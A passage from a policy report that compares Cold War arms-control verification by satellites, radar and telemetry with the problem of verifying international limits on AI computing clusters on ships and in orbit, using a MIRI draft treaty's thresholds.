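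An observer could not read the laser signals but could easily track the formation. From directly below, the cluster would appear about a third as wide as the full Moon, and an ordinary telescope could distinguish the individual satellites. Satellites launched together soon drift apart unless their operator keeps them together, so a group that stayed this compact for months would almost certainly be deliberate. If each satellite supplied 120 kW to its chips, like SpaceX's AI1, the cluster would use about 9.7 MW, and a 50 MW facility would need five or six such clusters.

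### What a formation would and would not establish

Companies could also fly satellites in formation to serve models too large for one satellite. Wang and colleagues calculate that satellites spaced evenly around an orbit at 800 km would be about 4,900 km apart, so splitting a model between neighbours would add at least 16.4 milliseconds per token. Within a formation 2 km across, the delay would be at most about 7 microseconds. Their simulation uses 20 groups of 16 satellites, each satellite equivalent to a GB300 rack, only to answer requests from millions of users, not to train models. Together, the groups would use about 45 MW.

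Some satellites fly in formation for purposes other than computing. SpaceNews reported that the Belgian company Aerospacelab had launched three radio-sensing satellites that fly in a triangle, as HawkEye 360's do. Three small satellites would be hard to confuse with 81 large ones covered in radiators, but an observer would need to know their size as well as their spacing.

A cluster could also train a model without flying in a tight formation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that a single beam could reach roughly the target speed at distances of up to about 300 km. Signals would take a millisecond to travel that far, which might slow training, but a line of satellites 300 km apart would look much like an ordinary constellation. Docking the parts together would remove the gap. Forethought describes Starcloud's long-term plan for a station with computing modules of about 40 MW each,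 attached to a central spine. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a single long satellite whose chips communicate over copper connections half a metre long. With either design there would be no formation to track, although the station would be large enough to photograph.

Forethought expects limited bandwidth between satellites to confine orbital data centres to serving models, at least early on. It considers Suncatcher's proposed links promising, but notes that they would have to connect enough satellites to match the internal network of a cluster on the ground. Radiation is another obstacle. In Google's tests, one of its AI chips made about one undetected calculation error per 17 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation). A chip in the planned orbit would absorb about 150 rad a year, which would cause roughly nine errors. If the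 cluster's 81 satellites carried 60 chips each, they would together make about five errors an hour. The researchers think this is probably acceptable when serving a model, but say the effect on training needs further study.

Better links, docked modules, more reliable chips or training methods that need less communication would each weaken the case that orbital clusters can only serve models, not train them. If the training across separate sites that Scher and Thiergart expect on land also worked in orbit, satellites could train a model together without flying close to one another. The absence of a formation would then no longer be evidence that nobody was training a model.

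### What observers have inferred from signals

Nobody seems to have published a case in which an outsider inferred a computing facility's activity from its traffic. The closest examples come from research on locating transmitters that jam or imitate satellite navigation signals such as GPS. Members of Clements's team had earlier located more than 30 interference sources across the Near East from one simultaneous recording by two satellites. To test its single-satellite method, the team had a satellite record imitation navigation signals from a ground station at a known position.

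That method works because a receiver processing the false signals attributes any frequency shift they all share to its own clock. Most of the shift comes from the satellite's motion relative to the transmitter, so the apparent clock error reveals where the transmitter is.

In one earlier case, researchers also inferred an operator's likely purpose from the signal. Real navigation satellites move at different speeds relative to a receiver, so their signals arrive with different frequency shifts. One jammer copied the navigation codes but not those shifts, which suggested that its operator wanted to block navigation rather than give users a false position. The researchers could infer this because the format of navigation signals is public. It also helped that the signal was strong, since a jammer has to reach receivers over a wide area.

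A shipboard cluster's satellite terminal would aim an encrypted signal at one satellite, probably in the same format that the satellite network's other customers use. A good recording of the signal might identify the network, and the terminal's position might identify the ship, but an analyst would not know whether the data came from an AI model or from the crew's video calls.

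## How did arms control verify treaties without inspectors on site?

From 1972 to 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range nuclear missiles without sending inspectors into each other's territory. They relied on satellites, radars and listening stations, and they wrote the limits to suit what those instruments could observe. The treaty texts and many of the disputes over them are public.

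Remote sensors were a fallback for verifying arms control treaties. According to a declassified history by the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that runs American spy satellites, Washington insisted on some form of on-site inspection in its arms talks with Moscow from 1946 to 1970, and Moscow usually refused any inspection before complete disarmament. Negotiators were discussing "existing means of detection" in 1961, and the Soviet side added the word "technical". The history places the full phrase "national technical means", which refers to a country's own remote sensors, in the 1963 test ban treaty, but that treaty has no verification clause. SALT I was the first agreement to give national technical means a legal role.

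### The promises of 1972

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the two SALT I agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. In Article XII of the ABM Treaty (text at the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) and Article V of the Interim Agreement, the parties agreed to verify compliance by their own means, in keeping with international law, not to interfere with the other side's means, and not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded verification.

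The ban on interference protected the satellites themselves. In a letter to Nixon, the State Department (1972) gave interfering with an orbiting satellite as an example of a violation. Soviet diplomats had called reconnaissance satellites illegal espionage in the early 1960s, so this was a considerable change. Garwin and Sagdeev, an American and a Soviet physicist, credit the ABM Treaty with setting the precedent of accepting such means of verification and banning interference with them.

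The concealment clause was weaker because it covered only deliberate measures and did not require either side to change its current practices in construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul. A shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could go on doing so. This worried the American delegation, which made a formal unilateral statement on 20 May 1972 stressing the importance it attached to the clause when crews were fitting out or berthing submarines.

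The parties set up a Standing Consultative Commission, which met in private, to discuss disputes about such cases. The State Department expected one side to raise questions based on what its satellites had found and the other to explain. In 1973, for example, American analysts noticed silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile fields. Soviet officials said the silos were for launch control rather than missiles, and the United States eventually accepted this after watching the construction progress.

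Critics in Washington judged the record more harshly. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* cites allegations that the Soviet Union had come close to violating SALT I, or had violated it, and was developing ways to hamper American monitoring. Heritage, a conservative think tank, was campaigning against the next treaty at the time. Such disputes were hard to settle in public. In the case of the unfamiliar silos, for example, the images that prompted the American question were secret.

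### Why they counted launchers and not warheads

The Interim Agreement barred both sides from starting to build new fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles. These launchers are usually silos, concrete-lined shafts that take many months to dig and never move, so a satellite that misses a silo on one pass can photograph it on another. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* reports that the Soviet missile force grew from about 1,000 to 1,500 during the talks, by some 200 a year. Missiles were much harder to count than launchers because spares could be stored in sheds.

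The Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (2021), a reprint of the agreement with a short commentary, gives the totals at signature as 1,054 American launchers and an estimated 1,618 Soviet ones, including those under construction. The agreement itself froze whatever existed and contains neither number. The Soviet total came from American intelligence, so the two governments could have disagreed about the count with no figure in the text to settle it.

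A protocol limited the United States to 710 launch tubes on 44 modern missile submarines, and the Soviet Union to 950 on 62. To go above its existing level, a country had to dismantle an older launcher for each new one. Dismantling had to begin no later than a visible event, the start of the new submarine's sea trials.

The agreement did not cover mobile land-based launchers. The American delegation wanted to ban them because they would be difficult to verify, but the Soviet Union refused. On 20 May 1972 the Americans withdrew the proposal and said they would regard any deployment as inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

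The bigger omission was warheads. A new kind of missile could carry several, each aimed at a different target and hidden under the nose cone. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), a history based on American archives, reports that officials in 1969 thought satellites and radars could monitor a ban on testing these missiles, because a test involves a launch and separate warheads falling on separate points. A ban on deploying them would need inspectors to look at the missiles, and Moscow rejected inspectors as too intrusive. Relying on sensors would work only until one side had tested the weapon enough to trust it, and the United States had begun testing in August 1968.

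Kieninger's account suggests that the limits of satellites were only part of the reason. Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, wanted to keep the new missiles, which they believed gave the United States an advantage. When Congress pressed for a ban, they proposed one that required on-site inspection, expecting the Soviet Union to reject it. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, favoured halting tests, but Nixon did not let him propose his wider freeze to the Soviets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that a moratorium implied trust in an unpredictable adversary. It is unknown whether Moscow would have agreed to a test ban.

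Launcher counts stayed accurate but became a poorer measure of each side's arsenal, because both sides could add warheads to their missiles without digging new silos. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy calculated that the 1,710 American missiles carried about 5,900 warheads, or some 3.5 each, against 3,700 Soviet warheads. The Soviet Union began deploying its own multiple-warhead missiles in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* notes that the agreement also did not cover bombers. Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* later argued that multiple warheads had made limiting launchers obsolete.

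### SALT II: rules made to fit the sensors

Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The US Senate never voted on it, but both countries said that they would respect its main limits, and the United States did so until 1986. The text in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* is many times longer than SALT I, largely because of definitions that turn hidden properties into visible ones:

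| What the parties limited | Why a satellite could not see it | The rule they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for missiles with several warheads | The missile stands inside a closed silo | If one launcher of a type has launched such a missile, every launcher of that type counts |
| Warheads on each missile | The nose cone covers them | No missile may carry more than the highest number in tests of its type |
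| Bombers with long-range cruise missiles | The missiles may be inside the aircraft | An exempt aircraft must look different from one that counts |
| New types of missile | Old and new may look alike | A change of more than 5 per cent in length, diameter, launch weight or payload makes a new type |

Counting launchers by type meant accepting some miscounts. In two Soviet missile fields, at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, some silos held single-warhead missiles and others held multiple-warhead missiles, and American analysts could not tell the silos apart. The parties agreed to count every launcher there as a multiple-warhead launcher. This used part of the Soviet quota on single-warhead missiles, but the United States no longer had to know what each silo held.

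The rule for warheads could have overstated the number deployed. The United States had tested its Minuteman III missile with seven warheads but deployed it with no more than three. Its 550 launchers held at most 1,650 warheads, but counting seven for each would have given 3,850. The United States promised separately not to test or deploy the missile with more than three.

Negotiators also worried that a country might use a missile test to practise releasing more warheads than the missile carried. The final stage of a multiple-warhead missile re-aims before releasing each warhead, and radars can track these manoeuvres. The parties therefore agreed to count every such manoeuvre, whether or not a warhead was released, and to allow no more of them in a test than the permitted number of warheads.

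The treaty introduced "functionally related observable differences" for aircraft, which are features visible to satellites that show whether a plane can do the job of a bomber. The Soviet Union had 31 Myasishchev tankers that shared an airframe with a bomber, and it had six months from the treaty's entry into force to make them visibly incapable of bombing. For bomber types already in service, any externally visible difference could distinguish planes with long-range cruise missiles from those without, even if the difference had nothing to do with carrying the missiles.

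Some limits came with a margin for measurement. SALT I let each side enlarge the dimensions of a silo by 10 to 15 per cent, which left open whether both depth and diameter could grow at once. SALT II replaced this with a limit of 32 per cent on volume. The two figures fit together, because a shaft that is 15 per cent wider and no deeper has

1.15² ≈ 1.32

times its original volume. From above, an analyst could measure the width of the shaft while it was open, but its depth was harder to establish.

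The treaty banned one Soviet missile, the SS-16, entirely, including production of its third stage. The SS-16's first two stages also made up the SS-20, a shorter-range missile that the treaty did not cover. The SS-20 travelled on a mobile launcher, and an observer who saw the launcher would have struggled to tell which missile it carried.

In the 1970s, American crews modernising Minuteman silos put up shelters against the weather. Soviet officials, whose government had refused inspectors, objected that the shelters blocked their satellites' view. A shelter could therefore hide a silo without any intention to cheat. The Americans made the shelters smaller, and SALT II prohibited any shelter over a silo that impeded verification.

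The two governments also began exchanging numbers. They agreed that on 1 November 1978 the Soviet Union had 1,398 launchers for intercontinental missiles, 576 of them for missiles with several warheads, and that the United States had 1,054, of which 550 were for such missiles. They would update the figures at each regular session of the Standing Consultative Commission. Each side could then compare its own count of the other's launchers with the declared number, which neither could do under SALT I.

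### Listening to missile tests

A missile on a test flight radios data called telemetry to its engineers, such as its acceleration and how fast it is burning fuel. This data was also valuable to the other side. The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper that two Ohio State University researchers wrote for a mock Senate hearing, explains that fuel flow is one way to calculate a missile's launch weight and how much it can carry. Without such figures, the 5 per cent limit on changes to a missile would have been difficult to check.

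Soviet engineers began encrypting some of their telemetry in the 1970s. SALT II allowed both sides to do this unless it impeded verification of the treaty. The rule was weak because a listener who can't read a channel doesn't know whether its contents matter. The United States later accused the Soviet Union of breaking the rule. When Soviet officials asked which data the Americans needed, the Americans would not specify, because the answer would have revealed what they could intercept.

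START, which George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in July 1991, removed most of this judgement. It required each side to broadcast all its telemetry and, with narrow exceptions, banned encryption and jamming. A protocol published by the Federation of American Scientists also required the country conducting a flight test to hand over tapes of the data within 50 days, so the observer would have the recording even if its own receivers had missed the broadcast.

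START also made satellite monitoring easier. On request, a party had to move its bombers, or its road-mobile launchers in a given area, into the open so that the other side could photograph and count them. It also had to report when it moved, converted or destroyed treaty-limited weapons. An earlier treaty, on intermediate-range missiles, had a similar rule for certain Soviet mobile-missile bases, where crews had to open the garage roofs and bring out the launchers within six hours of a request.

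With such cooperation, each state still used its own satellites but also relied on the other side's help, because the satellites photographed what that side had agreed to display. A display shows only the launchers that the other side brings out, but it is useful because analysts who know how many launchers a base has declared can investigate any others they find elsewhere.

### How confident did the observers need to be?

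American officials called the standard "adequate verification". In a Mershon Center paper, Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman define it as a level of verification that makes timely discovery likely enough to deter a significant violation. They argue that missing a trivial breach would not matter, and that suspicion could justify a question to Moscow long before there was proof.

Their case rests partly on a calculation. A new weapon goes through research, development, testing, production and deployment, and they thought that the United States had a fair to excellent chance of noticing every stage except research. Even if the chance of noticing each of the other four were only one half, the chance of missing all of them would be

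0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06.

This assumes that each stage gives the observer an independent chance of detection. If one weakness, such as a lack of coverage of one region, caused analysts to miss one stage, they might well miss the others too, and the true figure could be much closer to one half. The calculation is more convincing for a large missile, which has to fly many times before anyone can rely on it, than for a weapon that an army could test indoors.

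The best satellites of 1979 could distinguish details of an estimated 15 to 30 cm from 160 km away, about as sharp as the commercial images that Epoch AI's analysts now use. Satellite photographs were considered best for checking numbers of weapons, while radars and telemetry were better for checking a missile's qualities. The United States had recently lost its listening stations near a major Soviet test range because of Iran's revolution. Milburn and Watman argued that military intelligence needed more detail than treaty verification did, so a loss to intelligence did not necessarily do serious harm to verification.

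### Why inspectors came in after all

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. A complete ban is easier to verify in one respect, because a single sighting is enough to show a violation. But the missiles were small enough to carry on a truck, and satellites would not have seen a few stored in a warehouse.

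The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with a similar first stage. American inspectors therefore lived beside the SS-25 assembly plant at Votkinsk and checked what left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Other teams counted missiles at bases and watched crews destroy them. By 1991 the two countries had eliminated 2,692 missiles.

By then Gorbachev had accepted intrusive inspection, and some American officials who had demanded it for years had become nervous about Soviet visitors to their own plants. START extended inspection to long-range missiles because the treaty limited warheads as well as launchers. It credited each type of missile with a number of warheads, and inspectors could visit a base, choose a missile and check that it carried no more than that number.

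Baker reviewed the record of both kinds of treaty and found that the strongest inspection systems, including those for INF and START, have no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. A violation that nobody discovered would not appear in this record. Inspectors and satellites also worked together, so the record does not show how well either would have done alone.

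A later INF dispute comes closer to a test of remote sensing, because inspections under that treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. American officials later explained that Russia had flown the missile beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for certain purposes, and a shorter distance from a mobile one. Together, the tests showed that a mobile launcher could fire a missile with a prohibited range. Russia denied the accusation, and the United States did not publish its evidence. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. The intelligence findings had persuaded the US government and its allies, but did not make Russia comply.

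New START, in force from February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors counted the warheads on a chosen missile rather than relying on an assigned number. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would stay within the numerical limits.

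New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor ready. Its expiry ended the last binding limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals, the exchanges of data, and the ban on interfering with the satellites that monitored compliance. The United States and Russia can still photograph each other's silos and submarines, as they did before 1972, but neither has a treaty right to a display or an inspection if the pictures are inconclusive.

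### Bans on the seabed and in orbit

Most of these agreements concerned weapons on a party's own territory or in its own submarines, but some covered places that belong to no country. The oldest of these, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The United States launched its first pair of Vela satellites in October 1963, within days of the treaty taking effect, to look for violations from high orbit.

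Later Vela satellites carried light sensors to detect the distinctive double flash of a nuclear explosion in the air. The fireball brightens within a fraction of a millisecond, dims while the shock wave hides the hottest gas, and then brightens again. On 22 September 1979 one Vela satellite recorded such a flash over the far south of the Atlantic or Indian Ocean. Earlier double flashes the satellites had recorded came from real tests.

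A panel of scientists convened by the White House concluded in 1980 that the flash a US Vela satellite detected in September 1979 was probably not a nuclear explosion. The satellite's two light sensors had recorded different relative brightnesses, which suggested a source close to the satellite, such as sunlight reflecting off debris from a small meteoroid strike. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Naval Research Laboratory disagreed. Later research on underwater sound recordings and on radioactive iodine in Australian sheep strengthened the case that the flash was a nuclear test. Israel and South Africa are the countries usually suspected.

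The dispute persists because no aircraft or ship recovered debris that everyone accepted as evidence. Even researchers who are confident it was a bomb have had to argue separately about whose it was, because the location of an explosion over the open ocean doesn't identify the country responsible, as it usually does on land.

The United States kept investing in this kind of sensor. The National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) reports that the American nuclear security agency budgeted $170 million for space-based detection in 2020, nearly a third of its $543 million for monitoring and verification. A network of about 300 ground stations also monitors for explosions and samples the air under the comprehensive test ban of 1996, which has not entered into force.

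The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from the ocean floor beyond a 12-mile coastal zone. Any party may observe another's activities there, using its own means or another state's help, as long as it does not interfere. If doubts remain, the parties consult and can agree on an inspection of the object. If a party finds an installation and cannot tell whose it is, it must ask the states in the region. As a last resort, a party can go to the UN Security Council.

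No public dispute appears to have tested these procedures. That could mean everyone complied, nobody searched, or the weapons were never attractive, since a launcher fixed to the seabed cannot move like a submarine. SALT II went further by banning launchers for ballistic and cruise missiles on all seabeds, including those beneath each party's own internal waters.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit but gives states no way to check for them. It allows inspection only of stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies. A warhead inside a satellite would not show up in photographs and would emit little radiation, unlike the operating reactors that the Soviet Union flew on radar satellites.

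Observers could monitor the rockets more easily than what was in orbit. At its Tyuratam test range, the Soviet Union had built 18 launchers for a missile that would send a warhead around the Earth and bring it down before it completed an orbit. SALT II required the Soviet Union to dismantle 12 of the launchers and allowed it to convert the other six for testing other missiles. Satellites could confirm that this work had begun without seeing inside a warhead.

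A more recent case shows why the lack of a procedure matters. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, and linked it to Cosmos 2553, a Russian satellite launched two years earlier. They did not say that the satellite carried a warhead. Russia said the satellite was testing electronics under radiation. The Americans replied that its unusual orbit, about 2,000 km up, did not suit such a test. Trackers know where the satellite is, but the two governments disagree about what it is for.

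In the 1980s, the Canadian government commissioned Spar Aerospace to study PAXSAT, a pair of concepts for verification satellites. One of them, PAXSAT A, would have examined other spacecraft at close range with cameras and other sensors to judge whether they were weapons. Because weight is expensive to put into orbit, engineers avoid adding anything a satellite does not need, so it should be possible to infer a good deal about its function from its exterior. The study found the concept feasible with technology available outside the superpowers' secret programmes. No treaty called for such a satellite, and nobody built one.

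### A radar that satellites found and laboratories they missed

The clearest success of national technical means involved a radar building. The ABM Treaty allowed new radars for early warning of a missile attack only at the edge of a country, facing outwards. The State Department explained in 1972 that a warning radar deep inside a country could also guide a defence of the territory around it, and that a limit on interceptors would mean less if the radars for a nationwide system already existed.

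In the summer of 1983 American analysts identified a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border. Its face pointed north-east across Soviet territory. Work had probably started around 1979, so for several years either satellites had not captured the site or no one had recognised it in the images.

Moscow replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. The exception mattered because the parties had otherwise agreed not to deploy large radars whose electronically steered beams exceeded a potential of three million, defined as

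average emitted power in watts × antenna area in square metres.

Analysts could measure the area of the Krasnoyarsk radar's antenna from photographs, but they could not measure its power until it was switched on, and photographs could not prove its intended use. The United States argued that the radar violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because of its position, its orientation and its close resemblance to known early-warning radars. In September 1987 the Soviet government let American congressmen visit the unfinished site. It agreed to dismantle the radar in September 1989, and in October its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly admitted that the radar violated the treaty.

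Sensors supplied nearly all the relevant facts in 1983, but the admission came six years later, because the Soviet leadership had changed. The case suited satellites unusually well, because the rule concerned where a very large structure stood and which way it faced.

Satellites were much less effective at detecting the Soviet biological weapons programme. Its laboratories and production plants resembled civilian ones that made vaccines or antibiotics, and some also did civilian work. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system, and the Soviet Union violated it on a very large scale while serving as one of its depositary states.

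In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the cause, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that believable. British and American intelligence learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Satellites had photographed several of the sites, but it took people who had worked there to explain what the sites were for.

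Secret uranium enrichment falls somewhere between the two cases. Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors checked the nuclear sites that Iraq declared, but the National Academies point out that this did not prevent a weapons programme at undeclared ones. Western intelligence agencies also failed to recognise some of the most important buildings. The full extent of the programme emerged when inspectors searched the country after the war. The International Atomic Energy Agency responded in 1997 with a model agreement that gives its inspectors access to more places and more information.

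An exiled opposition group publicly revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, though American intelligence seems to have known of the site earlier. In November 2010, North Korean officials at Yongbyon surprised a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, by showing him a hall of what they said were 2,000 centrifuges. Satellites had photographed the building many times, and the nearby reactors were under constant scrutiny. Centrifuges use far less power than the older enrichment plants that Bernstein proposed to monitor by their warm roofs, so they gave off little heat that could attract attention.

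### Who owned the satellites

In 1972 only the United States and the Soviet Union had reconnaissance satellites that could verify a treaty. Both kept them secret from the public, even though their agreements referred to them. President Carter did not officially confirm that the United States used photographic satellites to verify arms control until October 1978, when he needed public support for SALT II.

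Other countries had to take the superpowers' word for what the images showed, and multilateral treaties did not solve this. Baker writes that the inspectors who look for undeclared nuclear facilities rely heavily on tips that national intelligence agencies choose to give them. A government can hold back a tip to protect a source, or because the suspect is an ally. It can also be wrong, as the United States was about Iraq in 2003.

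France proposed an alternative in May 1978, when President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing asked the UN General Assembly's special session on disarmament to create an international satellite monitoring agency. The agency would collect and analyse images for all member states to help verify agreements and investigate crises. A group of government experts reported in 1981 that the agency was technically feasible and could grow in stages, beginning with a centre to interpret images from existing satellites, then adding its own receiving stations and finally its own spacecraft.

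The experts estimated that even the complete agency would cost well under 1 per cent of the world's annual military spending. The United States and the Soviet Union both opposed it, since they would have lost the advantage of being the only countries able to monitor others by satellite. The United States argued that an international body could not protect sensitive information or agree on how to interpret images. The agency was never created. In February 1986, France launched SPOT, a civilian satellite with a resolution of 10 metres, and sold its images to any paying customer.

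## How far does the arms control record carry over to computing at sea and in orbit?

The SALT agreements limited objects that a satellite could photograph. Each new silo that American analysts found at a Soviet missile field added one to the count, whatever the missile inside was for. An agreement on AI would mainly concern what chips compute, which cameras, radar and thermal sensors cannot record. Governments could limit the hardware instead, much as SALT limited launchers rather than warheads. Whether remote sensors could check such a limit would depend on how small a cluster they had to find, and how soon.

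### What a limit would count

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement that the United States and China would lead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work towards AI that surpasses people at every cognitive task until developers can build it safely. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic calculations in training) and require prior approval for runs above 10²². Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips would also have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

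A satellite can help check the rule on hardware, because a cluster is a physical object, but it can't check the rule on training, which depends on the software and how long it runs. One barge could be used to run a model for users while an identical barge is used to train a banned one, and both could draw the same power and warm the sea by the same amount.

SALT had a similar gap between the launchers it counted and the warheads inside them, and SALT II closed part of it by assuming the worst about each type of missile. An equivalent rule for AI would treat every cluster as if it were always training. On the MIRI draft's assumptions, each H100-equivalent performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a 50 MW barge would pass 10²⁴ operations within 13 hours. The rule would therefore ban every such barge, including those that only ran existing models. The superpowers could accept some overcounting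 of warheads because nobody had a commercial use for the missiles.

Even a limit on a physical property can be hard to check from outside. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, capped the displacement (in effect, the weight) of warships. Several navies later built cruisers heavier than the 10,000 tons they declared, and rival navies could not weigh the ships to check.

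A declared facility may be the harder case. Observers could confirm how many Starmind satellites SpaceX had launched and roughly how much power each had, but the satellites would look the same if a government used some of them for a banned training run. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft posted on an AI safety forum, treats running an approved model for a banned purpose as the most difficult violation to catch. It proposes devices on the data centre's network cables that copy the traffic and give the verifier only short digital fingerprints of it. The verifier could pick fingerprints at random and require the operator to load the matching data into a sealed checking system. Cameras, sensors or guards would watch for tampering.

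These devices are not national technical means, but putting them in orbit would make them harder to tamper with. The operator could not open the satellite after launch, and trackers would probably notice any spacecraft that tried to dock with it.

### How the threshold changes the task

The table applies the MIRI draft's assumptions about chip speed to four facilities from earlier sections. The lower capacity figures assume Huawei chips with the same performance per megawatt as at Horinger, and the higher ones assume Nvidia chips with the same performance per megawatt as at Colossus 2.

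| Facility | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, 1,246 MW | 1,500,000 | 11 minutes |
| Barge, 50 MW in total | 22,000 to 55,000 | 5 to 13 hours |
| One AI1 satellite, 120 kW | 58 to 144 | 81 to 202 days |
| One Ocean-3 wave node, 30 kW | 14 to 36 | 11 to 27 months |

The times are optimistic, especially for the largest site, because chips in a big cluster spend much of their time waiting for one another.

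Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 H100-equivalents are easy to find and that intelligence services could probably track those with around 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult. They rate satellite and aerial surveillance as very useful at 10,000 and above and somewhat useful at 1,000, but do not rate it as useful at 100 or below.

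By these ratings, a 50 MW barge would be large enough to find, and a single AI1 would be far too small. But the ratings describe sites on land, where 144 H100-equivalents fit in one rack that could be kept in a basement. In orbit, the same rack needs about 600 square metres of solar panels, and radars would track it from its first day. At sea, small clusters would be about as hard to find as on land. A node like Ocean-3 could hold up to 36 H100-equivalents, more than twice the MIRI limit, and a radar satellite might not detect it.

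A cluster close to the limit would be hard to recognise even in orbit. Sixteen H100-equivalents need between 13 and 33 kW, and large communications satellites generate roughly 15 to 30 kW. Radars would still track the satellite, but the size of its panels would not distinguish it from a large communications satellite.

The MIRI draft also treats separate groups of chips as one cluster if data can pass between them at more than 25 Gbit/s, a speed chosen to exceed that of ordinary internet connections. A single Starlink laser link carries about four times as much. A constellation of small computing satellites with such links would therefore probably count as one cluster, even if each satellite held only a few chips. Trackers could count the satellites but not measure the capacity of the links.

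A higher threshold would suit remote sensing much better. If governments limited only clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, a 50 MW barge would exceed the limit at least twofold, so misjudging its size by a factor of two would seldom change the conclusion that it was over the limit. An operator would need 70 to 170 AI1 satellites to reach the same limit in orbit. Governments have limited a ban to what they could detect before. Scher and colleagues point out that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect.

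### How quickly could a violation happen?

The SALT monitors had time to notice new silos and missiles because the other country needed many months to dig a silo or test a new missile. Computing facilities also take time to build, about two years for Keppel's floating data centre. But once the chips are running, the 50 MW barge could finish a 10²⁴ FLOP run in the six days between two Sentinel-1 passes.

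Training real models that exceed the limit would take the barge only a little longer. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. The barge could complete the larger run in one to three days. A run a hundred times the limit would take three to eight weeks. That is long enough to capture several images, but they would show only that the barge was operating.

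An observer who waited for signs of operation would therefore often be too late. A useful warning would have to come while the facility was still at the shipyard or launch site, when the observer would know least about what was on board.

The size of cluster that matters may also shrink each year. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI ability by a factor of about 3 a year, and that chips do about 1.6 times more work per watt each year. Together, these trends cut the power needed by a factor of 4.8 a year. Training that occupied the 50 MW barge today would, three years later, take

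50 MW ÷ 4.8³ ≈ 0.45 MW,

or about four AI1 satellites for the same length of time. These rates are averages of past progress and may not continue. The MIRI draft would restrict research on both algorithms and chips, partly because a data centre with more efficient chips is easier to conceal.

### Coming close without permission

During the SALT years, the closest an American sensor could lawfully get to a Soviet silo was about 160 km, aboard a satellite overhead. An observer can lawfully get much closer to a computing facility on the high seas or in orbit.

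Ships and aircraft of any country may cross the high seas and another state's exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles (370 km) from the coast. Within its economic zone, a coastal state may set a safety zone of up to 500 metres around a fixed installation. From just outside the safety zone, a thermal camera with a 10 cm lens could distinguish details of about 6 cm, enough to show individual vents and pipes. The ship carrying the camera could also record sound, measure the warm water drifting past and log every supply vessel.

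Some coastal states dispute how far this freedom goes. China objects to foreign military surveillance in its zone, and in March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded the USNS *Impeccable*, an American surveillance ship, about 120 km south of Hainan. The freedom to approach a ship on the high seas also doesn't include the right to board it, which normally belongs only to the flag state, with exceptions such as piracy.

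No state owns the space around its satellites. The Outer Space Treaty requires states to show due regard for each other's interests, and to consult before any activity that might cause harmful interference, but it sets no minimum distance between satellites. The United States has flown inspection satellites near other countries' spacecraft in geosynchronous orbit since 2014. From 10 km, the Vantor camera that photographed a Starlink satellite could in principle resolve details half a centimetre across.

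An inspection satellite has to match its target's orbit to stay that close. Changing orbital planes takes a lot of fuel, so one inspection satellite could examine many satellites in the same plane but few in others. The operator could also move its satellite away.

An observer can do all of this without an agreement with the owner's government, so it would also work for a ship registered in a country that had not joined. Scher and colleagues encourage parties to look for banned work in such countries but do not require it.

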